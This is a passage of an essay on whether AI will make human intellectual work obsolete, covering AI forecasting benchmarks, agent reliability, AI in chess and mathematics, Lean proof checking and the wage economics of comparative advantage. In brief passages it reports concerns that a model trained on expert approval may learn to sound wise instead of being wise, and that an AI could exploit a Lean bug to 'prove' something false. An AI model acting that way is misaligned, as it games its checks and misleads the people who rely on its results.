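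Narayanan also points out that "AI that builds its own successor" can mean very different things. It could mean a program that tries small changes and keeps those that raise a score, which researchers have had for years, or a system that replaces the creativity of everyone in the world who works on AI. He thinks self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, but doubts that it will make AI as creative as people, because nobody has a clear test of creativity for it to improve on.

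Machines could surpass people even without an intelligence explosion, because being software gives them advantages. Training a tax adviser takes years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A company can copy a trained model in minutes and run as many copies as it has compute for. Software can also work quickly and cheaply. For example, Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he asked an AI forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several subagents, consulted 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8. A human superforecaster, one of the small group of people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave him an estimate of 5–10%.

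Speed and numbers help only if the machine is good at the task, since a thousand copies of a bad adviser will all give bad advice. Narayanan's broader objection to this premise is that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit people in most tasks. An ancient person would consider us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. He considers AI another tool, so he expects a race between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and he thinks people can win.

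However, biology also limits how much people can learn. A doctor who reads ten papers a day for forty years will have read about 146,000, and a model can train on far more than that in a few months. If learning matters most, the model has an advantage that no tool can give a person, since the tool doesn't put the papers in the doctor's head. A person working with a model might still outperform a model alone if the person contributes something the model lacks, so Narayanan's claim depends on what that contribution is.

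Narayanan also argues that some tasks have limits that apply to people and machines alike. For example, chaos theory implies that no person or machine, however intelligent, will ever predict the exact weather a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have such limits, and that people are already close to them.

### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor turned this into a prediction, which Alexander quotes. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that depends on chance.

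The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, shows why chance can make differences in skill hard to see. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The best possible forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. If most world events are like this, even a perfect forecaster can't score much better than a good one.

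Metaculus, a forecasting website, has tested AI against professional forecasters since 2024. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the two teams answered the same 99 questions in spring 2026. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had an hour and a half. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

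The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The second score means that they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25. Wilson (2026) reports the latest score, −0.26, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and a gap that small could easily be luck. Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. All 274 bots together scored −12.08, so running many AI systems at once doesn't guarantee a better answer, at least when most of them are weaker than the best.

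Other comparisons also suggest that AI has roughly caught up. In November 2025, the paper *AIA Forecaster* reported a statistical tie between one AI system and superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench. By July 2026 several systems had tied with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, warns that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

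Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes these results. The firm, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, points out that ForecastBench shows AI systems the current prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) checked the benchmark's 527 forecasters in August and found that none reliably beat the price. But the superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either, so this part of the benchmark can't distinguish good judgment from copying the price. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though a bot that searches the internet might still find market prices elsewhere.

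Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since a tie is not meaningful outperformance, but this is only weak evidence for it. If people are near the limit, the bots' scores should rise to about zero and stay there, whereas if the limit is much higher, they should keep rising. The two cases look the same until the bots have had time to pull ahead.

Daniel Reeves thinks there is little room left to improve forecasts. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on cinema takings. Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their games unpredictable. Metaculus' professional forecasters improve on blind guessing by 0.13 Brier points, while the best forecasts in the sports data improved on it by only 0.04, so world events leave more room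 for skill than sports do.

Alexander also made three rough estimates of the upper limit of forecasting skill. He used a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters about 35, and perfect foresight about 100. The last column of the table covers events that happen after a market of skilled people gives them a 50% chance. It shows the average probability that AI at each limit would give those events.

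| If AI could beat the best people by as much as ... | AI's highest score | AI's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prediction markets beat simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| the best human team beats other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs beat chess champions | 85 | 62% |

He admits these are guesses and gives a 70% chance that AI will end up far beyond the best people. The table also shows that "far beyond" may mean little here, since even the most optimistic estimate moves the forecast by only twelve percentage points.

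But human forecasters could lose their work even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. AI could still match the best people for $8 if chance keeps it from getting further ahead, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. For tasks like this, the claim should be that AI will do at least as well as people, rather than surpass them.

### Aiming at whatever is left

Profit is the best reason to expect companies to keep developing AI and to work on its remaining weaknesses. Employers still pay people to do the tasks AI does badly, and whoever automates those tasks can collect some of that pay. The argument holds even if development is slow, as long as a ban, a catastrophe or the rising cost of research doesn't end it.

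Small fields are the weakest targets for automation. If only forty people in the world can date a certain kind of medieval manuscript, no company will spend millions to replace them. The premise covers these experts only if AI becomes general enough to learn their work from a few examples, as a new student does, without anyone having to train it specifically for that work.

So far, researchers have had more trouble keeping tests hard than finding new targets. Experts wrote the roughly 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, in fields from classics to chemistry, after AI had mastered most earlier exams. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement.

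This comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress. Anthropic let its model use tools, while the 2025 models worked without them. The exam's makers had also removed questions that the models of the time could answer, which lowered the first scores. But a model that answers three quarters of these questions covers far more fields than any person could.

AI does much worse on tests that look more like a job. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley gave popular models job tasks from more than 50 industries, and every model scored below 25%, as The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then. The low scores are good evidence that in mid-2026 AI could know a great deal about a profession without being able to do its work. They do little to show that this limit will last, since scores on Humanity's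 Last Exam started even lower.

Both kinds of test leave out much of what a competent worker does. Somebody else has already decided what the task is and what counts as success, and nobody is harmed if the answer is wrong. Narayanan adds that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so that a company can safely give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless on its own. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two.

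His team therefore measured reliability separately, checking whether an agent gives consistent results, still works when its surroundings change slightly, detects its own failures and avoids irreversible ones. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliability matters more in long jobs. If a tax return takes twenty steps and the software gets each one right 95% of the time, with nobody catching its errors, only about 36% of returns will be correct.

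People can measure how reliable software is and train it to be more reliable, as they can with any other target. Narayanan himself hopes reliability will keep improving. The premise is harder to defend for work that nobody can measure.

### Work whose results nobody can check

AI learns fastest when a computer can grade its attempts. A computer can check a proof within minutes, so the model can try again thousands of times. But a company that changes its strategy may wait ten years to see whether the change was wise, and will never see what would have happened otherwise. Narayanan thinks this is why AI is far better at checkable tasks, and he calls creativity the "epitome of an unverifiable task".

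He suggests that AI lacks two things. People seem to build their ideas out of a few simple elements that combine in many ways, and they can improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it, for example by sleeping on it. He presents these as hypotheses that still need testing. They also concern today's systems, so they are a reason to expect slow progress on creative work, but not to think that no machine could do it.

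Even within forecasting, AI does worse where checking is harder. An ordinary question, such as who will win an election, has an answer within months. A conditional question might ask how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins. If that party loses, nobody can grade the forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is improving at these questions but is still worse than the best superforecasters.

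Questions about causes are harder still. If the party wins because the economy is already bad, a crash may follow without the party having caused it. To study such forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. The real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, but the project shows how researchers can make an uncheckable question partly checkable. Narayanan's team is doing something similar for research. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that scientists have solved but whose solution is not yet published, and those scientists judge the results.

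Uncheckable work may not stay human, because people get the same poor feedback on it as machines do. An executive who plans strategy for thirty years may see the results of only a few big decisions, and will mistake some of her luck for skill. If experts can tell a good strategy from a bad one, even slowly and with some disagreement, a model can learn from their verdicts. If nobody can tell, nobody knows that people are better at strategy than AI.

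Expert feedback can also mislead a model. A model trained to win experts' approval may learn to sound wise, which is easier than being wise, and in a field where answers can't be checked, people may not notice the difference for years. This seems a better reason than tacit knowledge or creativity to doubt that AI will surpass people in all intellectual work, because better AI doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse.

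### Every task, every testable task or most tasks

AI could surpass people at most intellectual tasks even if nearly all of these objections are correct. That would not be enough to make human intellectual work obsolete, because people are still needed as long as one essential task is left to them, such as the tax adviser's ten-minute conversation.

The argument does establish the stronger claim that, if development continues, AI will do every testable task at least as well as the best people. A task is testable if someone can tell better results from worse ones often enough to train a model. Testable tasks include tax returns, most programming, much of science and ordinary forecasting, though chance may limit AI to matching the best people at forecasting.

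The forecast extends to every task only if skill at testable work carries over to work that nobody can test. There is some evidence that it does. Within five months, Anthropic's models got better at choosing the next step in a research project, which takes judgment. But AI's weaker results on conditional forecasts suggest that the skill carries over only partly. Since a physical brain can make good judgments about strategy or history, a machine could too, and with enough time one probably will. Until then, someone could accept all four premises for testable work and still reasonably prefer a human judge's decision in a hard case, where no later event will show who was right.

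## Two fields where AI passed the best humans: chess and mathematics

Chess and mathematics are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to test, because every game has a result and a computer can check a proof one step at a time. AI passed the best people at chess about twenty years ago and at proving theorems in 2026, so both fields offer evidence about what happens to people once machines outperform them.

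### Chess engines and their human partners

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in their games, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. Only a handful of people have ever passed a rating of 2,800.

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who was rated about 2,800, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue played too few games to have a rating, and six games are weak evidence about who is stronger. Kasparov had won their first match a year earlier. The best players could still draw matches against programs for a few more years. Vladimir Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. But a purpose-built machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of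 the ten best players in the world, by 5½ to ½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. In 2009, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with results equivalent to a rating of 2,898.

Meanwhile Kasparov had started playing with engines instead of against them. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary fast games a month before, but this time they drew 3–3 because the engines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

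The most famous result of this kind came in 2005, when a website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with engines, but the winners were two American amateurs, rated 1,685 and 1,398, who ran several programs on three ordinary computers. They knew which program to trust in which kind of position and which moves to analyze longer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that even Hydra was no match for a strong player with a weak laptop. Many people took freestyle chess as a sign of what work would become, including the economist Tyler Cowen in *Average Is Over* (2013).

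Teams of humans and engines still did better than unaided engines at a freestyle event in 2014, but by about 2017 engines playing alone were finishing at the top. No single match marks this change as clearly as Kasparov's defeat marks the point when engines passed the best humans. The engine Stockfish is now so strong that a person who overrules it is almost always making a mistake. Its rating is above 3,600, while the human record, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014, is 2,882. Engines earn their ratings by playing each other, so these aren't exactly comparable with human ratings, but a gap of 750 points would give Carlsen about 1.3 points in every hundred games.

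Human partners remained useful for perhaps twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. They helped by compensating for the engines' weaknesses, and each new version had fewer. Chess also has a ceiling, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, almost every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. A human partner can't add much to an engine that already makes nearly perfect moves. In work without such a ceiling, a partner might stay useful for longer.

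### Paid chess after the engines

Nobody needs a grandmaster to find a good move any more, because free programs find better ones. Yet people still earn money from chess, in some ways more than before. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and in 2025 the Esports World Cup added chess, with a prize fund of $1.5 million. Strong players also make a living from lessons and streaming.

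This growth didn't extend to world championship prize money. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, while Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, which is much less after inflation. Much of the boom came from the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess player rather than from engines, but engines did make the game easier to follow, because a spectator can now see at a glance who is winning.

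In the terms used for the tax adviser, chess players are outperformed and unneeded for good moves, but they aren't uncompetitive, because their customers pay for a game between people. Keeping the game between people requires a rule against using engines and staff who catch players breaking it. The tax adviser's clients don't care who fills in the form, so she has little reason to expect the same protection. Chess also supports only a small number of professionals, most of them modestly paid.

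### Mathematics from July 2025 to November 2026

Mathematics went through a similar change much faster. FrontierMath is a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched this tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

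Open problems are a better test of whether AI has passed people than benchmark questions, whose answers somebody already knows. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described this as the first AI proof that would probably have got into the field's top journal if people had written it without AI.

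Within months, AI moved on to harder problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of its seven Millennium Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. Another, the Navier–Stokes problem, asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, OpenAI produced a case in September in which a smooth outside force acts on a smooth three-dimensional flow until the equations no longer give a smooth solution. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reported that this took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent if all of them ran the whole time.

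On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Counts range from 377 results to 722 papers, depending on what they include. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of the results came from a simple prompt. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium Problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026).

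On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, posed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For primes below one trillion, for example, the estimate can be off by only about a million. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that by the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

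Hardly anyone expected this so soon. According to Williams, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, AI has passed people in speed and range but not yet on every problem.

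### What mathematicians did about it

The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026) reported that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in August, assumed that AI will become superhuman at mathematics, and discussed what would be left for people. One speaker, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, imagined a future in which mathematics stalls anyway. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), he stresses that this is a story about present trends continuing, not a prediction. In his view, the danger comes from how universities and journals work. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he argued that people could come to understand mathematics more deeply even as its production depends less on their understanding.

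On 11 September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had probably found new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The signers fear that if companies produce solutions without that process, people will have the answers but lose the ideas. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

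Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics is in crisis but didn't sign the letter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and see understanding as the means. For them, AI has taken over the part they love. He also reports a professional loss, because his group at Cambridge studied how people find proofs so that computers could do the same, and language models learned to find proofs without any of the group's insights.

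Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, disputes the signers' claim that the people who control AI will largely decide whether mathematics benefits. He thinks it depends more on how well mathematicians adapt, since they are free to give jobs and promotions to people who explain what an AI has proved. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician who was also dissatisfied with the declaration, points out that the profession had rewarded long publication lists for decades before AI could produce papers. Both are right that mathematicians control their own rewards. But paying people to explain theorems doesn't show that people are needed for it, and Cowen himself expects someone to use AI to produce and teach understanding.

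STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its submission rules. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list shows 1,665 for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or many more without new rules. The organisers worry that people can now submit a paper on an important problem without understanding the problem or the proof. Under the 2027 rules, every author must be human, nobody may be an author on more than five papers, and each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid an AI-generated presentation and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

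A proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, and STOC now asks for evidence of that understanding separately. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT propose that universities do something similar when they hire, by judging candidates on talks, discussion and mentoring and no longer treating papers alone as decisive. These measures resemble the ban on engines in chess, but chess fans pay to watch people play, while taxpayers fund mathematicians partly because mathematics is useful. If machines produce the useful theorems, universities will need another reason to pay for human mathematicians, and teaching may be the best one they have.

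### Which parts of the work AI has taken over

AI's takeover is clearest in proving theorems. Etingof and Gerovitch write that models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. If everyone stopped proving theorems by hand, the supply of new ones would barely fall, so people are nearly unneeded for most of this work. The largest result is an exception. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role as he and Claude repeatedly tried to get closer to a proof, much as the freestyle chess players worked. But Alpöge also says he could not keep up with Claude near the end, and the October results didn't need a partner like him, so the period of useful teamwork may be far shorter than it was in chess.

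A computer can check the steps of a proof written in Lean, but it can't check whether the theorem written there is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of at least 3. A natural way to state the theorem in Lean is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy the equation. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this mistake in two lines of code, but stating the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

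The Yang–Mills proof had a subtler version of this problem. Five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed it for OpenAI. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues announced that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The Fields medallists had made the same complaint about AI results in general.

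So far, AI has increased the demand for human checkers, which fits the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification will become the scarce resource. The demand may not last, since a model could learn to compare a formal statement with an informal one. Formal checking already works well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one have failed. Aaronson (2026) also warns in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean has had bugs, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could use one to "prove" something false.

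Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants mathematicians to give more credit for what he calls motivated explanations. A proof may begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, whereas a motivated explanation first shows the problem that the definition solves. It may also start from a wrong idea and repair it. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that no program will ever certify such an explanation the way Lean certifies a proof, but that people can usually tell whether each new idea has a clear origin.

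By that standard, AI's record is mixed. The mathematician Steven Strogatz uses AI as a tutor for subjects outside his field and finds it very good. But when Alpöge asked Claude for a readable version of the Riemann proof, the attempts ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he published none of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. AI can explain what people already understand, but there is less evidence that it can explain its own longest proofs.

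**Choosing questions.** In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to mathematics and decide what they want to happen. All the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed, so they provide no evidence that AI can choose good ones. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh likewise contrasts progress as working through a checklist of major problems with progress as an open-ended activity that depends on what people want from it.

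Mathematicians choose a question partly because it interests them and partly because of where they guess it will lead. They can keep choosing by interest for as long as they care about mathematics, because a machine can't be right or wrong about what interests them. Guessing where a question will lead is a skill, and Anthropic's test of choosing the next step in a research project suggests that models are getting better at it.

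**Understanding.** A machine can't understand something for you, but people may manage without understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls it "in some sense, a luxury" and compares mathematicians with navigators, who once needed great skill to find their longitude and now use GPS. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years working out the ideas in the Riemann proof for themselves, which suggests that they want to understand it even if they don't need to. It is less clear whether they can maintain their understanding if they stop solving problems. Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven, and later found that the attempt helped him understand part of his coursework much better. AI has been able to do research for less than a year, so nobody knows yet whether students who never have to struggle like this will understand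 less.

### Fields without a proof checker

Williams gives two interpretations of the Riemann proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky sees it as the warning sign people had named in advance for dangerously capable AI. The other interpretation is that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The low scores on job tasks in mid-2026 fit the second interpretation better, though both could be true at different times.

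Most work lacks the automatic grading that helped AI improve so quickly at chess and mathematics. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides knowledge work into producing something, verifying that it is correct, and judging whether it is what one wanted. He argues that AI has quickly cut the cost of producing. The Yang–Mills review shows how much work can remain after something is produced, even when a computer does most of the verifying. An economist estimating the effect of a tax cut or a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case has no program like Lean to check the answer.

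The speed of the change in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to fields that have no proof checker. The surge in submissions to STOC is a better guide, because AI can produce work in bulk whether or not a program can check it. A law firm that can order a thousand memos a day will have the same trouble finding people to read them, and it will have no program to reject the bad ones. In the short run, experienced lawyers could have more work, or nobody might read the memos carefully.

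Chess players could also tell when their help had stopped mattering, because teams of humans and engines no longer beat engines alone. Lawyers and executives have no comparable test. A firm might keep paying someone to approve an AI's decisions for decades after her changes had begun to make them worse, or dismiss her while she was still catching serious mistakes. Either error could take years to discover.

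## Why some work might stay with people even if AI does everything better

Firms, customers and courts might have good reasons to give people work that machines do better, although a firm that keeps paying someone whose changes make an AI's decisions worse is making a mistake. The economist Daniel Susskind calls these reasons limits to automation and describes three: comparative advantage, preference for human work, and moral demands for human judgment. He thinks each would leave some paid tasks for people even if machines did every useful task more productively, but each could weaken as machines improve.

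A job that survives for one of these reasons may no longer involve much thinking. If a judge reads out a verdict that a machine wrote, the court may still need her there, but the machine has done the intellectual work.

### Comparative advantage

The producer who gives up the least other output to do a task has the comparative advantage in it. Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 100 market analyses or 1,000 translations, while an hour of a person's time can produce either one analysis or two translations.

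| One hour of | Analyses | Or translations | Translations given up per analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A person's time | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The machine is far faster than the person at both analysis and translation. But the machine could produce ten translations in the time it takes to write one analysis, while the person could produce only two in the hour an analysis takes her, so she has the comparative advantage in analyses. If she writes one, the machine can use the time it saves to produce ten more translations, whereas customers would get only two more if she spent the hour translating.

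The same reasoning works however good the machine becomes, unless its trade-off between the two tasks is exactly the same as hers. Her pay is another matter. An hour of her work saves a hundredth of an hour of compute, so no employer will pay her more than a hundredth of what that hour costs. If compute rents for $2 an hour, her wage can't exceed 2 cents. If it rents for $5,000 an hour, her wage could reach $50, although she does the same work in both cases. Comparative advantage guarantees her a role, but not a living wage. (Restrepo's wage formula, which set the tax adviser's fee at $3 a return, is a general version of this calculation.)

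Even this role makes sense only if employing the worker takes very little compute. Her work saves a hundredth of an hour of compute, or 36 seconds. If explaining the job to her and checking the result takes more than that, the employer does better to leave her out.

Her comparative advantage can also shift to a different task. Suppose a new model writes analyses ten times as fast, so that an hour of compute now yields 1,000 analyses or 1,000 translations. An analysis now takes the machine only as long as one translation, but it still takes her as long as two, so she should switch to translating. If compute costs $5,000 an hour, her hourly wage falls from $50 to $10. She still has a comparative advantage, but it is no longer in analysis, which she may have spent ten years training for.

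### What an hour of compute will cost

Whether people can live on such wages depends largely on the price of compute. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that this price could stay high. In his example, an AI doctor using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, so it goes there and the patient sees the human doctor.

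Many technologists tell Smith that he has underestimated how cheap compute will get. He replies that abundant AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so society gives up more and more when it diverts AI from its best use.

This reply leaves out the supply of compute. If compute earns $2,000 doing engineering work and costs $5 to provide, investors will build more of it until the least valuable use it is put to is worth about $5. Long before then, they will have built enough to see patients too. Comparative advantage comes from the theory of trade between countries, where each country has a roughly fixed number of workers and can't manufacture more when they are scarce. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Steve Newman likewise objects that the model relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the conditions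 it was made for.

When Smith reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that he had only called plentiful, well-paid jobs possible. They require a limit that applies to AI and not to people, such as a shortage of chips or a law restricting the land and energy data centres may use. He thinks chips may be limited enough without a law, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. However, each new factory also makes far more computing power than the last, and computing power has become much cheaper over the decades even as factories have become more expensive. A legal limit on data centres would do more for wages than the rising cost of factories, at least in countries that enforced it.

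Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, is more pessimistic. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he guessed at a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within the next 20 years, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. He said this is a forecast about wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

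### What happened to working horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, and for a long time new technology increased the demand for them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how overall demand for horses grew or at least held steady as canals spread in England from about 1750. Some observers had expected the canals to put many horses out of work, because a horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods.

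The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, more than a century into the Industrial Revolution. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread, fewer than two million were left. Clark, quoted in *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012), writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but this wage "did not pay for their feed".

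Smith disagrees about the feed, which got cheaper. He thinks the expensive things were city land for stables and the human labor of looking after the horses, both of which earned more in other uses once people had motor vehicles. Either way, a horse cost more to keep than its work was worth, and comparative advantage didn't prevent that.

The same test applies to the person who writes analyses. If she needs to earn $10 an hour to live, compute has to rent for at least $1,000 an hour. She may also come to need more than $10. Data centres and people both need energy and land, so if AI's owners bid up the price of both, her living costs rise, while her wage depends on how much compute they build. Smith considers this the real economic danger of AI, though he expects most governments to step in before people starve.

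That expectation is reasonable, and the comparison with horses fails here because people can own shares in the machines and elect governments that tax them. A horse could do neither, and its owner decided whether to keep feeding it. The history of horses is therefore good evidence that a worker's pay can fall below the cost of her upkeep, but poor evidence about what happens to her afterwards.

Most horses in rich countries no longer do useful work. People keep them to ride, to race or for company, and better tractors haven't changed that.

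### Work that people want from a person

For some work, customers prefer a person even when a machine does it better. The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that human involvement is part of what its customers value. Imas's *What will be scarce?* gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

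Imas expects this sector to grow as machines make everything else cheap. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Once food was cheap, people spent their extra income on other things. He thinks they will spend the savings from AI on care, education, hospitality, art and other services where they value the person providing them. He counts nearly 50 million Americans who already work in such fields. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an emerging consensus that relationships will be what people have left once machines can do everything else.

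The economist Philip Trammell replied to Imas that history also suggests the opposite. At any one time, the rich spend more than the poor on things that only people can provide. But although people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, they spend a share of roughly zero on human performers, because inventors kept giving them new things to buy instead. A playwright will have to compete with both machine-made plays and entertainments that nobody has thought of yet. But in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell also argues that even a mild preference for human work could matter a great deal, and suggests that the best preparation may be to learn a skill like playing the banjo rather than to invest in companies like Nvidia.

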